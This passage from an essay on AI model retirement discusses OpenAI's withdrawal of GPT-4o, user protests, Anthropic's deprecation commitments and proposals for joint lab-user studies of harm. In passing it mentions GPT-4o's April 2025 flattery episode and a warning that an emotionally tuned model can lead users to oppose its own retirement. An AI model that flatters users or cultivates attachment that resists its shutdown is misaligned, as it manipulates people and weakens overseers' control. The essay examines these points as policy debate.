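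Altman then said that OpenAI would decide when to retire GPT-4o by watching how many people used it. This was less sensible, because usage doesn't measure how badly the remaining users would take the loss.

Altman also promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026). Individual users got 15 days, while business and education customers got about nine weeks for GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep using some older models for a limited time so that they can adapt and "wrap up ongoing projects". People who used GPT-4o to manage a disability or finish a novel could have used more time for the same reasons.

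OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.3 Instant also reflects what users said about tone. That may well be true, but users attached to GPT-4o still had little stability. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so anyone who had settled on it as a substitute lost it 26 days after losing GPT-4o.

Anthropic has made more promises in advance. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the downsides of retiring it, along with safety risks and possible harm to the models themselves. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said it still had to retire models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. It also publishes tentative retirement dates,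 such as "not sooner than February 5, 2027" for Claude Opus 4.6, and a support page for people who are losing a model they care about.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to all paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the model's unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers as reasons, and makes no commitment to do the same for other models. Campaigners cite this as an example for OpenAI to follow. It shows that a lab can keep one old model available, but Anthropic didn't base the decision on evidence that losing Opus 3 would hurt anyone, so the decision doesn't help labs work out how to weigh such evidence.

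### How much should users' evidence count?

Although a company knows how its models perform in general, Wu argues that it lacks users' knowledge of what a model does in their own lives and what breaks when it changes. An update can improve average performance and still ruin something that a minority of users depended on. Wu wants companies to consider users' experience when deciding on a major change, instead of hearing about it through complaints afterwards.

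Community-collected evidence is persuasive about which effects to look for. It is less persuasive about causes, because a user who felt worse in March doesn't know how the month would have gone with GPT-4o, and neither does the company.

Others think the attachment itself is the harm. Keeman and Keeman report a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon put it more harshly in November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." On this view, passionate protest is a symptom of the harm, so stronger protest strengthens the case for removing the model.

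But people would also protest if they lost a good therapist. If helpful and harmful models are about equally likely to produce devoted defenders, we can't tell from that devotion which kind GPT-4o was. Later outcomes are more informative. If the most attached users were doing better a year after the removal than similar users who had kept the model, that would support Roon's view. Even if people were dependent on GPT-4o, that alone wouldn't justify removing it suddenly. Doctors often withdraw addictive drugs gradually because stopping at once can be dangerous.

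Users also resent the argument because it tells them that they don't know what is good for them. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* calls this paternalistic, and 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to portrayals of GPT-4o users as addicted, deluded or fake. If every objection counts as a symptom, users have no way to show that the argument is wrong about them.

A lab may also fear that giving in to one campaign will invite more. Protests have continued since August 2025, but people have also lost more models since then, and the main GPT-4o petition is older than OpenAI's reversal. The worry is partly justified, because if labs reward volume, people will organise campaigns over harmless changes too. Once nine in ten harmless retirements set off a campaign, the ratio in the example falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and the lab can learn nothing from campaigns. Ignoring users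 would also waste the information. The lab can instead announce beforehand what evidence will influence its decision, such as dated records that an outsider has checked, and say that the number of posts will not. That would give people a reason to collect better evidence, but also to forge it.

Orben and Matias object to companies that demand proof while holding the data that could provide it. They propose that when a company obstructs independent research and isn't open about its own safety testing, less evidence should be enough to start trying out remedies. Otherwise the company benefits from not looking for harm. OpenAI can't fairly fault Duchesne and Xu for lacking figures that only OpenAI can produce.

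Their proposal reduces the evidence needed to test a remedy, but it doesn't make a weak survey more accurate. A company's silence is also ambiguous. If OpenAI had reassuring figures, it would have some reason to publish them, so silence should make outsiders slightly more suspicious. But a company facing lawsuits may keep quiet whatever its data show.

### Studies that labs and users run together

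Both sides would trust a result more if they had designed the study together. Matias's proposals appear in Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which describes how the American consumer organisation wants to work with the public. People who have run into a problem help define it, researchers collect data, and the participants help interpret the results. Reports of severe but unconfirmed harms would go on a public "bad if true" list, and would move up, down or off it as evidence came in. An entry would mean someone should investigate, without implying that the harm is real.

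For GPT-4o, a joint team could start with the campaign's library of more than 1,300 testimonies. To avoid hand-picked cases, it could draw 100 at random and ask their writers for dated records. If eight of them had records showing that they got worse after each removal and better in between, the whole library would contain about 100 such documented cases, though this would not give a rate among all users. The team should also look for harm in the success stories. The case file lists "Medication reduced or eliminated" among GPT-4o's benefits, but someone who stopped taking a drug because a chatbot made them feel better may have been in danger.

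A campaign can reach people who have left ChatGPT and would never open an email from OpenAI, and the company can supply a random sample of everyone else. An outside statistician should hold the survey responses, and each side should write down in advance which results would change its mind. Otherwise, either side could dismiss a result it dislikes as the other's doing.

A lab won't tell a user group about a model's retirement weeks before it tells everyone else, but a joint monthly survey that was already running wouldn't need advance notice. Users could also try a successor before the lab sets a retirement date. After the flattery episode of April 2025, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers test a model before launch. If it invited people who rely on the old model, it would learn what they miss while it could still change the new one.

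One joint study, a blind comparison of GPT-4o with its successors, has a deadline. OpenAI was due to withdraw the first version of GPT-4o from its API on 23 October 2026 and will withdraw the rest on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). After the January date, the comparison will be possible only if OpenAI agrees to run the old model.
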